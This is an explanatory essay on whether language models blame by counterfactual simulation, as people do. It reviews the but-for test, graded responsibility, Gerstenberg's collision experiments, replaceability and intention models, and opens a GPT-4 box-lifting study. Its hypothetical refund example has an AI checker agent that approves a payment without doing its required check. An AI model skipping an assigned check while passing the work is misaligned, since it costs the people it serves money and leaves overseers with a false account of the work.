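# Whether language models assign blame by simulating what would have happened, as people do

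## What it would mean to blame by counterfactual simulation

People often decide who is to blame for a bad outcome by imagining how things would have gone had someone acted differently. After a car hits a pedestrian, one witness says the driver would have stopped in time at a lower speed, while another says the pedestrian would have stepped in front of any car. Both statements are counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened had something been different. Counterfactual simulation means working out such a claim by changing one thing in a model of the situation and letting the rest play out. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, names three ingredients: a mental model that can generate events, the ability to intervene on that model, and the capacity to simulate what follows. According to his counterfactual simulation model, people use these to judge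 what caused an outcome and who was responsible for it.

Language models now make judgments of this kind too. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. People ask these models who was in the wrong in a family quarrel, and software developers ask them which step made an automated job fail. It is not obvious whether the models reach their answers by anything like simulation, partly because "cause", "blame" and "as people do" can each mean several things.

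An AI agent is a language model that acts as well as writes. The model picks an action, such as a database search or a payment. Other software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model picks again. The full sequence is called a run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) represents a run as a starting state s₀, followed by pairs of actions and observations from (a₁, o₁) to (aₙ, oₙ), and an outcome score y between 0 and 1. The written record of a run is its transcript. A judge is a language model that assesses another agent's finished work or conduct, often from the transcript. An overseer is a language model that watches another agent at work and can intervene.

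### Cause, responsibility and blame

To cause an outcome is simply to bring it about, as a hurricane does when it wrecks a harbour. English speakers may say the hurricane is "to blame", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) distinguishes this causal sense of the word from the blame of a moral agent. Responsibility is the degree to which people attribute an outcome to an agent, given the agent's causal role, control and knowledge. Blame is moral criticism of the agent for a bad outcome, after people have weighed excuses and justifications.

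If a doctor prescribes a drug with no way of knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies of it, the doctor caused the death but is hardly responsible for it. People can also be responsible for a death without being to blame. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a real case, a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot dead a drunk barrister who had aimed a gun at the police. The marksmen were fully responsible for his death, because they knew that shooting him could kill him and chose to fire. But the inquest found that they had used reasonable force in defence of themselves or others, which removes the ground for blaming them.

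The exact boundaries between these concepts are partly conventional. The doctor example comes from Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), which allows that the doctor may bear the full degree of responsibility, 1, and considers his ignorance only in assessing blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) follows attribution theory from social psychology and treats a lack of foreknowledge as reducing responsibility too, which is probably closer to how people talk.

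Halpern also describes a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the ten knows whose. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. Halpern defines an agent's degree of blame, roughly, as the responsibility it should expect to bear given what it knows (or ought to know). For each marksman that is 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0, or 1/10. Nine people therefore carry some blame for a death they did not cause, which does not fit Yu and colleagues' view that responsibility is a prerequisite for blame.

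People can use imagined alternatives both to decide who caused an outcome and to weigh excuses. According to Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), people who think a harm was deliberate consider the agent's reasons, and good reasons reduce the blame. People who think it was an accident consider whether the agent should have prevented it. They also consider whether the agent could have prevented it, which is a counterfactual question. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to a later version of this theory, Spellman argues that blame may also influence the causal reasoning that was supposed to come before it.

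### The but-for test and how overdetermination defeats it

The simplest counterfactual test of causation is the but-for test, under which X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test for factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The test is appealing because a defendant's act seems to have made no difference if the harm would have happened anyway.

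The but-for test runs into trouble when each of two causes is enough to produce the outcome. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have burned down alone. The house would still have burned if either fire had been absent, so by the test neither caused the damage, a conclusion that courts reject. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the London siege is an instance. The post-mortem found wounds to the brain, heart and liver, each capable of killing the barrister. He would still have died if any one of the shots had missed, so by the test none of the three marksmen caused his death.

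One repair, the NESS test, requires only that a cause be a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, even if the outcome would have happened without that cause. Each fire passes, since each belongs to a set that would have burned the house without the other fire. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, keeps the counterfactual but makes responsibility a matter of degree. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent's act. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so N is 0 and each of those voters gets 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must switch before any single vote matters, so each voter gets 1/6. The same formula gives each of the three marksmen 1/3.

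The test has another weakness that this arithmetic doesn't address, which is that it doesn't specify what should replace the act being removed. Suppose someone negligently destroys a ship's life preserver and a sailor later drowns without one. In the imagined world without that act, is the life preserver intact, or have heavy seas destroyed it anyway? The test's result depends on which replacement people imagine, and this problem arises often with AI agents.

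### A refund that three agents got wrong

Suppose a shop uses three AI agents to handle returns. A customer returns a 200-dollar coat six weeks after buying it. Under the shop's current policy, she should get half the price back. The retriever, which looks up the policy, fetches an outdated version that allows a full refund. The payer follows it and enters a refund of 200 dollars. The checker is supposed to compare the refund with the current policy before the shop sends the money, but it approves the refund without checking, so the shop pays 100 dollars too much.

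All three agents pass the but-for test. The payer would have entered 100 dollars if given the current policy. The wrong sum would also not have gone out if the payer had entered 100 dollars anyway, or if the payment had been properly checked. Chockler and Halpern's formula does not separate the agents either, because N is 0 for each, so each gets a 1. Benchmarks that need a single culprit break such ties by convention. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for instance, takes the earliest step that passes the test.

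The agents can be ranked once each one's act is replaced with a realistic act instead of a perfect one. Suppose another search of the same files would return the current policy nine times in ten. An agent in the payer's place, with an official-looking document in front of it, might notice the date and stop one time in ten. A check done with ordinary care would catch the mismatch six times in ten. These figures are made up, but one could measure such rates.

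| Agent | What it did | Passes the but-for test | Chance that a realistic alternative act would have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Fetched the outdated policy | Yes | 0.9 |
| Payer | Paid the wrong sum by following it | Yes | 0.1 |
| Checker | Skipped its check | Yes | 0.6 |

Such a number is the total probability of the things the agent might have done instead that would have changed the outcome. In symbols, p = Σ P(a′) × c(a′), where P(a′) is the probability of the alternative act a′, and c(a′) is 1 if a′ changes the outcome and 0 otherwise. For the checker, a careful comparison (probability 0.6) catches the error and a cursory one (0.4) misses it, so p = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, use a formula of this form for people working in pairs.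 *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a formal version in which an agent with a 0.8 chance of stopping the outcome ranks above one with a 0.4 chance.

Realistic replacements also matter outside engineering. Courts, as Gerstenberg notes, use a reasonable person test, which depends on how a reasonable person would have acted in the defendant's position. In separate work on replaceability, Gerstenberg and co-authors model people's judgments of responsibility by what would have happened if someone's contribution had needed replacing.

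The three chances add up to 1.6, and nothing requires them to add up to 1, so they are not shares of the fault. Shah points out that when two errors cause a failure only jointly, testing them one at a time counts the same failure twice. The chances also don't measure blame. The checker had a clear duty and ignored it, so someone could reasonably blame it more than the retriever, particularly if the outdated policy was labeled "current".

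### Three meanings of "as people do"

Suppose a judge reads the refund transcript and names the retriever as most to blame, and most people do too. This kind of agreement between verdicts is easy to test by giving the judge and people the same cases and comparing their answers. Yu and colleagues did this with 32 models, which had to rate responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none. The best model gave exactly the same label as humans 58 percent of the time. The human labels came from two psychology experts, and the benchmark keeps only the questions on which they agreed, so it probably leaves out many of the cases people argue about.

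Judges can reach the same verdict by very different rules. One that always blamed the earliest mistake in a transcript would also name the retriever. If the shop had forgotten to upload the new policy, any search would have found the old one, and the retriever's chance of changing the outcome would fall from 0.9 to nearly nothing, with the order of events unchanged. Someone who imagines alternatives should then move blame away from the retriever, while a judge following the earliest-mistake rule would still blame it. Evidence that a model shares people's sensitivity to what would have happened comes from pairs of cases like these, which differ in one respect.

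Xiang and colleagues described pairs of contestants lifting a box together and asked people and GPT-4 how much credit or blame each contestant deserved. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at .90 for credit but only .46 for blame. Even for credit, when two contestants had exerted equal force, people gave more to the weaker one, who had tried harder, while GPT-4 credited the two about equally. That version of GPT-4 dates from early 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model's ratings can correlate highly with people's without being sensitive to the same factors.

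In the most demanding sense, a model blames by counterfactual simulation if it reaches its verdict by simulating what would have happened otherwise, as people are thought to do. There is some direct evidence that people do this. Gerstenberg describes an experiment that tracked viewers' eyes as two balls headed for a collision. Viewers who had to judge whether the first ball caused the second to go through a gate looked along the path the second ball would have taken by itself. Viewers asked only about the actual outcome looked there much less.

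Eye tracking can't be used on language models, and their written reasons are a poor substitute. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) warns that such explanations are often rationalisations after the fact. Researchers can also study a model's internal activity. Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from this activity whether an agent in the story had acted intentionally, then altered the activity and checked whether the model's verdict changed. This is better evidence than an explanation because it involves an intervention. But a model might represent intention well without simulating an alternative, and *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* argues that internal analyses alone cannot establish that models and people share a mechanism.

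Even if a model's verdicts often match people's, we can't infer that it reaches them the same way, because different processes can produce the same results. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared people with agents running on three leading models on 30 short psychological tasks. On 13 tasks, the agents' performance was statistically indistinguishable from people's. But a classifier could tell them apart by how they had worked, for example the order of their clicks. It scored 0.88 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.55 when it used performance alone. None of the tasks concerned blame, and click patterns are only outward signs of a process. The study shows that inferring a process from matching results can fail, but it doesn't show that the inference fails for blame.

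Some researchers are more hopeful. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators on language models and linguistics, expects models and people to converge on similar mechanisms to some degree, though it grants that one must be explicit about whether a claim concerns what a system computes or the steps it takes to do so. By contrast, Walter Quattrociocchi, in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, writes that a model producing "if-then" counterfactuals is only completing patterns from text, not imagining anything. That may be true, but it is also a claim about the steps a model takes, and the comparison of answers and justifications he reports cannot prove it.

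Better tests use cases where shortcuts give the wrong answer. Gerstenberg points out that a child's correct answer to a counterfactual question shows little unless the child needed counterfactual reasoning to reach it. Overdetermination is useful here because the rule "no cause, no effect" fails when a second cause would have produced the effect anyway. Passing many such tests makes simulation more plausible but does not prove it. Failing one does not rule it out either, since Millière and Rathkopf (2026) caution in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that a model may fail because of something incidental to the ability being tested.

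### Agreeing with people and being right

All three meanings use people as the standard. A developer who wants to fix the refund system cares instead whether the judgment is correct about what would have changed the outcome. Suppose most readers blame the payer for entering the wrong sum. A judge that also blames the payer agrees with people but misdirects the developer, because nine times in ten another payer would have done the same thing.

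Not every such gap is due to human error. In one of Gerstenberg's animations, a character tries to stop another from reaching a star that a block already makes unreachable. The attempt changes nothing, but viewers still hold the first character responsible because of what it wanted. This is sensible as a judgment of moral character, though it would be false as an answer about what made the difference to the outcome.

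At least for AI agents, one can check correctness in this sense by replay, which means restoring the run to an earlier state, changing one thing and letting the agents continue. Shah redraws a single step from the same model many times and measures how the spread of outcomes shifts. Replay still requires choosing what to put in place of the removed act. *Who Broke the System?* uses the ideal action, which would bring back the three-way tie in the refund run. Redrawing the step could break the tie, but it shows only what the same model would otherwise have done. No replay can give a correct amount of blame, because blame also depends on duties and excuses, which replay doesn't measure.

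The standard a test applies depends on where its answer key comes from. Shah checks the method on small artificial systems with a planted cause, so a wrong answer there is wrong about the counterfactual. Yu and colleagues use the shared opinion of two experts as their key. The best model disagrees with those experts 42 percent of the time about how much responsibility or blame someone deserves, and in those cases it may or may not be mistaken about what would have happened.

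## How people judge cause and responsibility by imagining alternatives

The ranking of the three agents in the refund example depended on how often a realistic alternative act would have changed the outcome. Psychologists explain people's judgments of cause and responsibility in a similar way. They have tested this explanation mostly with animations of colliding balls, because they can rerun an animation without one of the balls and see what would have happened.

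### Replaying a collision without one of the balls

In a typical clip, ball A runs into ball B, and B then rolls through a gate in the wall. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) propose that people judge whether A caused B to go through the gate in three steps. They start with a mental model of where the balls, walls and gate are, how the balls are moving, and roughly what happens when things collide. The researchers liken this model to a video game's physics engine, the part of the program that works out how objects move. People then remove A from the model and leave everything else unchanged. Finally, they simulate the altered scene and note where B ends up.

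Nobody can tell exactly where a ball would have rolled, so the researchers add noise to the simulation. From the moment the collision would have happened, their program turns B slightly off course at each time step, by a random angle, and it repeats the whole simulation many times. The proportion of simulations in which the outcome changes is A's score for whether-causation:

P_W(C → e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(C))

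Here C is the candidate cause, e is the actual outcome, S is everything that happened in the scene, and e′ is the outcome with C removed. Suppose B went through the gate, but misses it in 80 of 100 simulations without A. The score is 0.8, and people should mostly agree that A caused B to go through. When B misses, the same formula measures how much A prevented it from going through. In one clip from the experiments, B missed the gate but went through it in 572 of 1,000 simulations without A, so A's score for prevention is 0.572.

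This adds the viewer's uncertainty to the but-for test. The animation itself is deterministic, so without ball A, ball B would definitely have gone in or definitely have missed. In the refund example, the probabilities instead represented real variation in what another search or another payer would have done.

### How well the model fits people's judgments

In a preliminary study, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed 18 clips to two groups of 41 people. One group judged whether A had caused B to go through the gate or prevented it, and the other judged whether B would have gone through without A. The groups' average answers correlated at .96. But the clips also differed in what actually happened, so people might have judged from something visible in the collision without imagining an alternative.

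The next experiment, with 82 people, was designed to rule that out. It used pairs of clips in which the balls moved in exactly the same way. In one pair, A knocks B away from the gate. A brick stands where it would have blocked B anyway in one clip, and out of the way in the other. No ball touches the brick in either clip. People said A prevented B from going through the gate when the path would have been clear, and that it didn't when the brick would have stopped B. In other pairs, even the positions of the objects were identical, and the clips differed only in whether a teleport that could carry B to the gate was switched on. People judged the two clips in a pair differently, which a theory based only on how the balls moved and collided can't explain.

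Each participant answered both the causal and the counterfactual questions. Among those who answered the counterfactual questions first, the two sets of answers correlated at .99. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters had already asked these people to imagine A's absence and then shown them what would have happened. The other participants judged the causes before anyone mentioned counterfactuals, and their answers still correlated at .92. They were somewhat more willing to call A a cause in a few clips where B would have gone in regardless, possibly because they also cared about how B got there.

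The eye-tracking experiment described earlier gives more direct evidence of the mental process. Gerstenberg reports that when viewers had to answer a causal or counterfactual question, about a quarter of their quick eye movements before the collision ended near B's imagined path, compared with 8 percent for viewers asked only about the actual outcome. Viewers looked along the imagined path more often when it was hard to tell where B would have gone, which makes sense if they were trying to work it out. But the eye movements don't show that people run many noisy simulations, as the computer program does, because one look along the path and a rough sense of doubt would probably produce much the same pattern.

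Gerstenberg and co-authors found a similar correspondence in scenes where nothing moves. They showed people a stack of blocks on a table and asked how responsible one block was for the others staying on the table. The ratings rose with the proportion of blocks that a second group of people expected to fall if that block were removed. Features such as the height of the tower predicted the ratings less well.

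### Four ways to make a difference

Whether-causation alone doesn't explain people's judgments when a scene has several candidate causes. Suppose a moving ball hits a stationary ball, which hits a stationary target and knocks it through the gate. Without the middle ball, the moving ball would have hit the target itself, and the target would probably still have gone in. Judged by whether-causation, the middle ball therefore deserves little credit, but people give it quite a lot.

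Gerstenberg and colleagues add three more tests. The test for how-causation, which a ball either passes or fails, is whether a tiny change to the candidate's starting position would have altered exactly when or where the target went through. In symbols, P_H(C → Δe) = P(Δe′ ≠ Δe | S, change(C)), where Δe is the outcome, including its exact time and place. The test for sufficiency is whether the candidate would have made the difference if all the other candidates had been absent. The test for robustness is whether it would have made the difference if the others had started from slightly different positions.

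A preliminary check screens out objects that made no difference even to the details of the outcome. The model then adds up the scores, giving each test a weight estimated from people's ratings. These are the scores it assigns in five scenes of the kind philosophers argue about (where two balls share a row, their scores agree to within 0.01):

| Scene | Ball | Whether | How | Sufficient | Robust |
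|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: a moving ball hits a middle ball, which hits the target | Moving ball | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| | Middle ball | 0.34 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Joint causation: two balls hit the target together, and neither could have knocked it in alone | Each ball | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Overdetermination: two balls hit the target together, and either could have knocked it in alone | Each ball | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
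| Double prevention: one ball knocks away another that would have blocked the target | Ball that clears the way | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Preemption: one ball knocks the target in just before another would have | Ball that hits | 0.23 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| | Late ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overdetermination row has the same structure as the two fires that burn down a house. On a scale from 0 to 100, the fitted model starts at 11.0 and adds 29.0 for whether-causation, 25.3 for how-causation and 32.0 for sufficiency, each multiplied by the ball's score. Each ball gets about 66 in joint causation, where whether-causation adds the most because the target needed both balls, and about 68 in overdetermination, where sufficiency adds the most because either ball was enough. People rated the balls about equally in the two scenes, which a but-for test alone cannot explain.

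The researchers tested the model by asking 41 people to rate the responsibility of two balls in each of 32 clips. Whether-causation alone correlated with the average ratings at .61. Adding how-causation raised the correlation to .82, and adding sufficiency raised it to .87. A rival model built from ten features of what actually happened, such as speed and contact, reached .77. The researchers left robustness out because in these clips it rose and fell almost exactly with whether-causation, so the experiment provides no evidence for or against it.

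The rival model also has more in common with the counterfactual model than the comparison suggests. Its most important feature by far was whether a ball transferred force to the target, which in these clips is identical to the counterfactual model's how-causation. The paired clips are therefore stronger evidence than the comparison that people need counterfactuals to judge causation.

Participants also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. The version with all three tests was the best description of 39 of the 41 participants, but its median correlation with a single person's ratings was only .64. Some people cared mostly about how the target got through the gate, while others cared more about whether a ball was needed or sufficient. So in double prevention, some rated the ball that cleared the way close to zero and others rated it highly. A language model that disagrees with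 the human average on such a case may still agree with many people.

### Sharing responsibility in a group

The sufficiency test borrows from work by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl on actual causes, meaning the causes of one particular event. They describe a situation with variables and equations. If Billy and Suzy throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would break it, the equation is "the bottle breaks = Billy's rock hits OR Suzy's rock hits". When both rocks hit at once, the bottle would have broken even without Suzy's. But if Billy's had missed, the breakage would have depended on hers, and for Halpern and Pearl that is enough to make her hit a cause. Each of the two merged fires is a cause for the same reason.

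The difficulty is deciding which imagined changes to allow. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's then flies through the space where the bottle was. If we could freely imagine Suzy not throwing, the breakage would depend on Billy, and his throw would count as a cause too. Halpern and Pearl avoid this by adding variables for whose rock hits and holding fixed the fact that Billy's didn't. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so she caused the breakage and he did not.

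Chockler and Halpern's formula grades an agent's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent. Experiments have generally found that people hold someone more responsible the closer that person's action came to being decisive.

The formula doesn't explain why people feel less responsible as the number of bystanders grows. If ten bystanders see an accident and none calls for help, a call from any one would have been enough. N is therefore 0 for each, and all ten get a 1, the same as a lone bystander. Lagnado and colleagues explain the effect by adding a second quantity, how critical a person's contribution looked before anyone acted, which is lower when many others could have stepped in.

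Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, ask what would have happened if someone had needed replacing. In their experiments, a village builds a ship with one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor, who all do their part. If the carpenter had said no, the village would have asked its other carpenters one at a time. When pᵢ is the chance that carpenter i would have agreed, the chance of finding a replacement is

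replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With one spare carpenter who is free half the time, replaceability is 0.5. With three such spares, it is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. Each extra spare raises replaceability by less than the one before, and the model predicts that responsibility likewise falls by less each time.

Wu and Gerstenberg tested this in three experiments with 100 people each. Half of the participants judged craftspeople, and half judged gears in a machine. When only the number of spares varied, the model's predictions correlated with average ratings at .99 for craftspeople and .96 for gears. These correlations are weaker evidence for the model than they seem, because Chockler and Halpern's formula predicts a similar curve, and so does a simple count of the people or gears.

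The second experiment also varied how busy the spare craftspeople were. A contributor with four spares got an average rating of 63.3 when the spares were mostly free and 69.5 when they were mostly busy. The number of spares can't explain this difference, since it was the same in both cases. In the fitted model, the chance that a given spare would help is 0.75 when the spares are mostly free and 0.25 when they are mostly busy. Replaceability is then 0.996 and 0.68, respectively, and the predicted ratings are 64 and 68.

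But the difference is only six points on a 100-point scale. For 17 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople, a model in which replacements don't matter best described their judgments. The first experiment had a similar minority, and one participant explained that the ship needed all three trades, so all three workers were equally responsible. A language model that ignores replacements would therefore resemble a sizeable minority, even if it differed from the average.

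The third experiment varied how likely the contributor had been to help. An earlier theory, counterfactual potency, holds that how much a counterfactual matters depends on how easy its "if" part is to imagine, multiplied by how likely its "then" part is to follow. A carpenter who was always going to help should therefore get less credit, because a refusal is hard to imagine. The ratings leaned the other way, noticeably for gears and only weakly for people. Wu and Gerstenberg compare two killers to show the problem with the theory. Potency implies that a killer who never wavered is less responsible than one who nearly changed his mind, which seems wrong.

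### Adding what the agent intended

People have intentions, unlike gears and billiard balls. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg use animations in which a red character tries to reach a star before time runs out. A blue character, the only one that can move boxes, tries to help or hinder the red one. Their model of the blue character's responsibility has two parts.

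One part infers blue's intention from its moves. The model begins by treating helping and hindering as equally likely and updates after every move, using Bayes' rule. Suppose a helper would push a certain box aside 80 percent of the time and a hinderer 20 percent of the time. If blue pushes it aside, the probability that blue is helping rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The other part removes blue and simulates red's route many times, with some randomness in red's choices, to see how often the outcome changes. The prediction is a weighted sum:

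responsibility = α + β₁ × intention + β₂ × counterfactual

Here α is a baseline and β₁ and β₂ are weights estimated from people's ratings. An earlier conference paper by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences*, tested a similar model on 24 scenarios. Each of four groups of 50 people judged either the counterfactual, blue's intention, blue's effort or blue's responsibility. The later work used simple characters in one experiment and, in another, let blue deceive red, for example by picking up a box as if to help and then leaving it in the way. The table gives the correlations with average ratings of blue's responsibility.

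| Predictors | Conference paper | Later work, simple characters | Later work, deceptive characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention and counterfactual | .94 | .93 | .92 |
| Intention alone | .84 | .90 | .83 |
| Counterfactual alone | .82 | .68 | .86 |

The model that combined intention with the counterfactual did best every time, but how much the counterfactual added depended heavily on the scenarios. With simple characters, intention alone did almost as well, so a judge that read intentions accurately and never considered what would have happened could agree with people very closely. With deceptive characters, the counterfactual had the larger weight, and the combined model best described only 14 of 50 individual participants. Wu and colleagues suggest that people were less sure of both intention and the counterfactual in those scenarios and differed in which they relied on.

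In a third experiment in the later work, people judged red's responsibility for its own failure. The two characters met twice in the same setting, and red failed the second time. People who had also watched the first meeting rated red's responsibility at 72.7 on average, compared with 44.0 for people who hadn't, since red should have learned what blue would do. Here the model changes red's beliefs instead of removing a character, and checks whether red would have succeeded if it had learned properly from the first meeting. Its predictions correlated with the ratings of red at .79.

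People also give credit for what an action reveals about someone's ability. Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, in *Lucky or clever?*, compare a goalkeeper who dives to the less likely corner and saves the shot with someone who bets on the less likely colour of a spinner and wins. People give extra credit for the save because it suggests skill, and less for the bet because it was a poor decision that happened to succeed. Their model combines how much the action changes what we expect of the person with how close it came to being decisive. Only the second part is a counterfactual about the outcome, so simulation can't fully explain how people judge responsibility.

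### Causes as transmitted force

Some philosophers and psychologists think people can judge causes without imagining alternatives. In production theories, also called process theories, one event causes another when a continuous physical process carries something, such as force, between them. Phillip Wolff's force dynamics model is a psychological version. In this model, if fans blow a toy boat onto a new course and into a cone, they "caused" it to hit the cone. If the boat was already heading for the cone and the fans blew from behind, they "enabled" it to hit the cone. The choice of word depends only on the directions of the forces and on whether the boat reaches the cone.

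Production theories easily handle cases that are problems for the but-for test. Two rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment both transmit force to it, so both are causes. In preemption, only the ball that hits the target counts as a cause, not the late ball. Production theories also explain why people gave almost no causal credit to the ball that cleared the way in double prevention, since it never touched the target.

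The paired clips are a serious problem for theories that base causal judgments on force, because the forces are the same in both clips of a pair. Gerstenberg and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chang in which a toy train knocks down a house of cards. An agent either pushes the train or opens a gate that would have stopped it, and only pushing transmits force. People rated the two actions as equally causal. They gave lower ratings when a second train would have knocked the cards down anyway.

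However, in a series of studies with adults and children from different cultures, Shultz found that a plausible mechanism strongly affected judgments, while information such as the timing of events had little effect. The simulation model can accommodate both results because it treats the transfer of force as one way of making a difference to how an outcome happens (how-causation). It can also reproduce Wolff's distinctions between words. According to Gerstenberg, "enabled" fits a cause that affected whether the outcome happened, while "caused" requires that it also affected how it happened.

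The notion of force is hard to apply to failures to act, because they transmit nothing. Wolff and colleagues responded by adding "virtual forces", which would have been present if something had been different. They seem to concede the main point, because a virtual force is itself a counterfactual. A force theory would also need a lot of adapting before it could apply to the checker in the refund example.

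### Unusual causes and imagined correlations

A forest fire needs both a spark and oxygen. If either were missing, there would be no fire, so both get a whether-causation score of 1. But people say the spark caused the fire. One explanation is that people weigh alternatives by how normal they are. Oxygen is always there, so people rarely imagine a world without it. The simulation model, as Gerstenberg and colleagues present it, does not include expectations about what is normal. They avoided the issue by naming the candidate causes in their questions and by making each ball equally likely to help, hinder or do nothing.

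People prefer unusual causes in some situations and usual ones in others. Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, illustrate this with a game. Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes. The first box holds one green ball and nine black ones, and the second holds four blue balls and six black ones. She draws green and blue. If she needed both colours to win, people tend to give the unlikely green ball more credit. If either colour would have been enough, they tend to give more credit to the likelier blue ball.

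A model by Icard and colleagues predicts this reversal by combining necessity and sufficiency. If q is how often people imagine the candidate cause happening, its strength is (1 − q) × necessity + q × sufficiency. When both colours are needed, each ball has a necessity of 1. The green ball's sufficiency is 0.4, the chance that the other ball is blue. If q matches each colour's real probability, the green ball scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94, and the blue ball scores 0.64.

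Quillien and Lucas propose something different, that people judge an effect size over many imagined cases. For each draw in an imagined round, people keep what really happened with probability s, and otherwise redraw at the usual odds. The value of s that fitted their data best was 0.73. Green therefore turns up in 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 76 percent, of the imagined rounds, and blue turns up in about 84 percent. The causal strength of each ball is the correlation, across these rounds, between drawing it and winning. Applied to Alice's win, the three measures give:

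| Measure | Both needed: green | Both needed: blue | Either enough: green | Either enough: blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether-causation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Necessity and sufficiency | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Correlation over imagined rounds | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Whether-causation can't distinguish between the balls under either rule, while the other two measures rank them as people do. The robustness test could partly fix this if it redrew the other ball at its usual odds. Green would then score 0.4 and blue 0.1 when both are needed, and 0.6 and 0.9 when either is enough. But the simulation model's version of the test only shifts objects slightly, and even redrawing the other ball wouldn't account for how unusual the ball being judged was.

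We can't tell from the reversal whether Icard's model or the correlation account is right. Quillien and Lucas reanalysed nine earlier studies, including one on how much each state caused Joe Biden's victory in the 2020 election, and found that both accounts fitted well. Even a version of their own model with s set to 0, in which people ignore what actually happened, fitted reasonably well. Their four new experiments, mostly on more complicated games, favoured the version of the correlation account in which people imagine cases close to what actually happened.

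The correlation account also relies on counterfactuals, and differs from the simulation model mainly in how people use them. It explains why one necessary cause seems more important than another. But it assumes that people already know how the causes work together, and doesn't explain how they would figure out where a ball would have rolled. Quillien and Lucas describe sampling as a convenient way to state their theory and don't claim that people really draw samples. A more direct calculation could produce the same judgments, so a close fit between the formula and the ratings of people or a language model would not show that either simulates many cases.

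### Where the simulation account is weakest

The model fails most clearly on preemption, where one ball knocks the target in just before another would have. With the fitted weights, the model gives the first ball about 75 out of 100, while almost everyone gave it close to 100. The model's rating is lower because the target would have gone in anyway, which apparently doesn't affect people's ratings here.

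Gerstenberg and colleagues point out that people don't always drop an object from their mental model when it did nothing, so that rule can't explain why they would ignore the late ball. The brick in the paired clips did nothing either, but people's judgments depended on where it stood. The researchers raise the possibility that people discard objects that would have caused the same outcome but keep those that would have prevented it. Halpern and Pearl's method gets the right answer for Suzy and Billy, but only as a yes or no, so it doesn't explain the ratings. Quillien and Lucas set preemption aside as a question about what counts as a cause at all, which comes before the question of which cause matters most.

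A deeper worry is that the account can't yet predict which alternative a person will imagine in a new case, and different alternatives can lead to different verdicts. With billiard balls, the natural change to imagine is removing one. With people the choice is less clear, and the models use a different change in each setting: removing the blue character, correcting the red character's beliefs, or swapping one carpenter for another. Gerstenberg lists how people choose among such changes as an open question.

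## What agents did and what they could have done: the direct test of language models

It is mostly clear which alternative people imagine when only one thing could easily have been different. Xiang, Landy and colleagues (2023), in *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks*, asked people about pairs working together on tasks such as lifting a box. The partners can't change their strength or the weight of the box on the spot, so the natural thing to imagine changing is how hard each of them tried. Across four experiments with 717 participants, the best description of people's judgments combined how hard someone tried with how hard they or their partner could have tried. The same held in separate data from 99 people.

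Xiang and colleagues later gave the box-lifting scenarios to three OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4. This is still the most direct published test of whether language models, when assigning blame, consider what someone could have done.

### The box-lifting task

The scenarios describe a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant has a strength from 1 to 10, which is the most force they can exert. Their effort is the percentage of that strength they use, so their force is strength multiplied by effort. The pair lifts the box if their combined force is at least its weight, which also ranges from 1 to 10.

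In each of the 55 scenarios, the two contestants have the same strength, the same effort or the same force, which helps to show which of the three a judge relies on. If the contestants are equally strong, the one who tries harder also exerts more force, so a judge who favours that contestant could be relying on effort or force. If they exert equal force, the weaker one must have tried harder, and a judge who relies on force should treat them alike.

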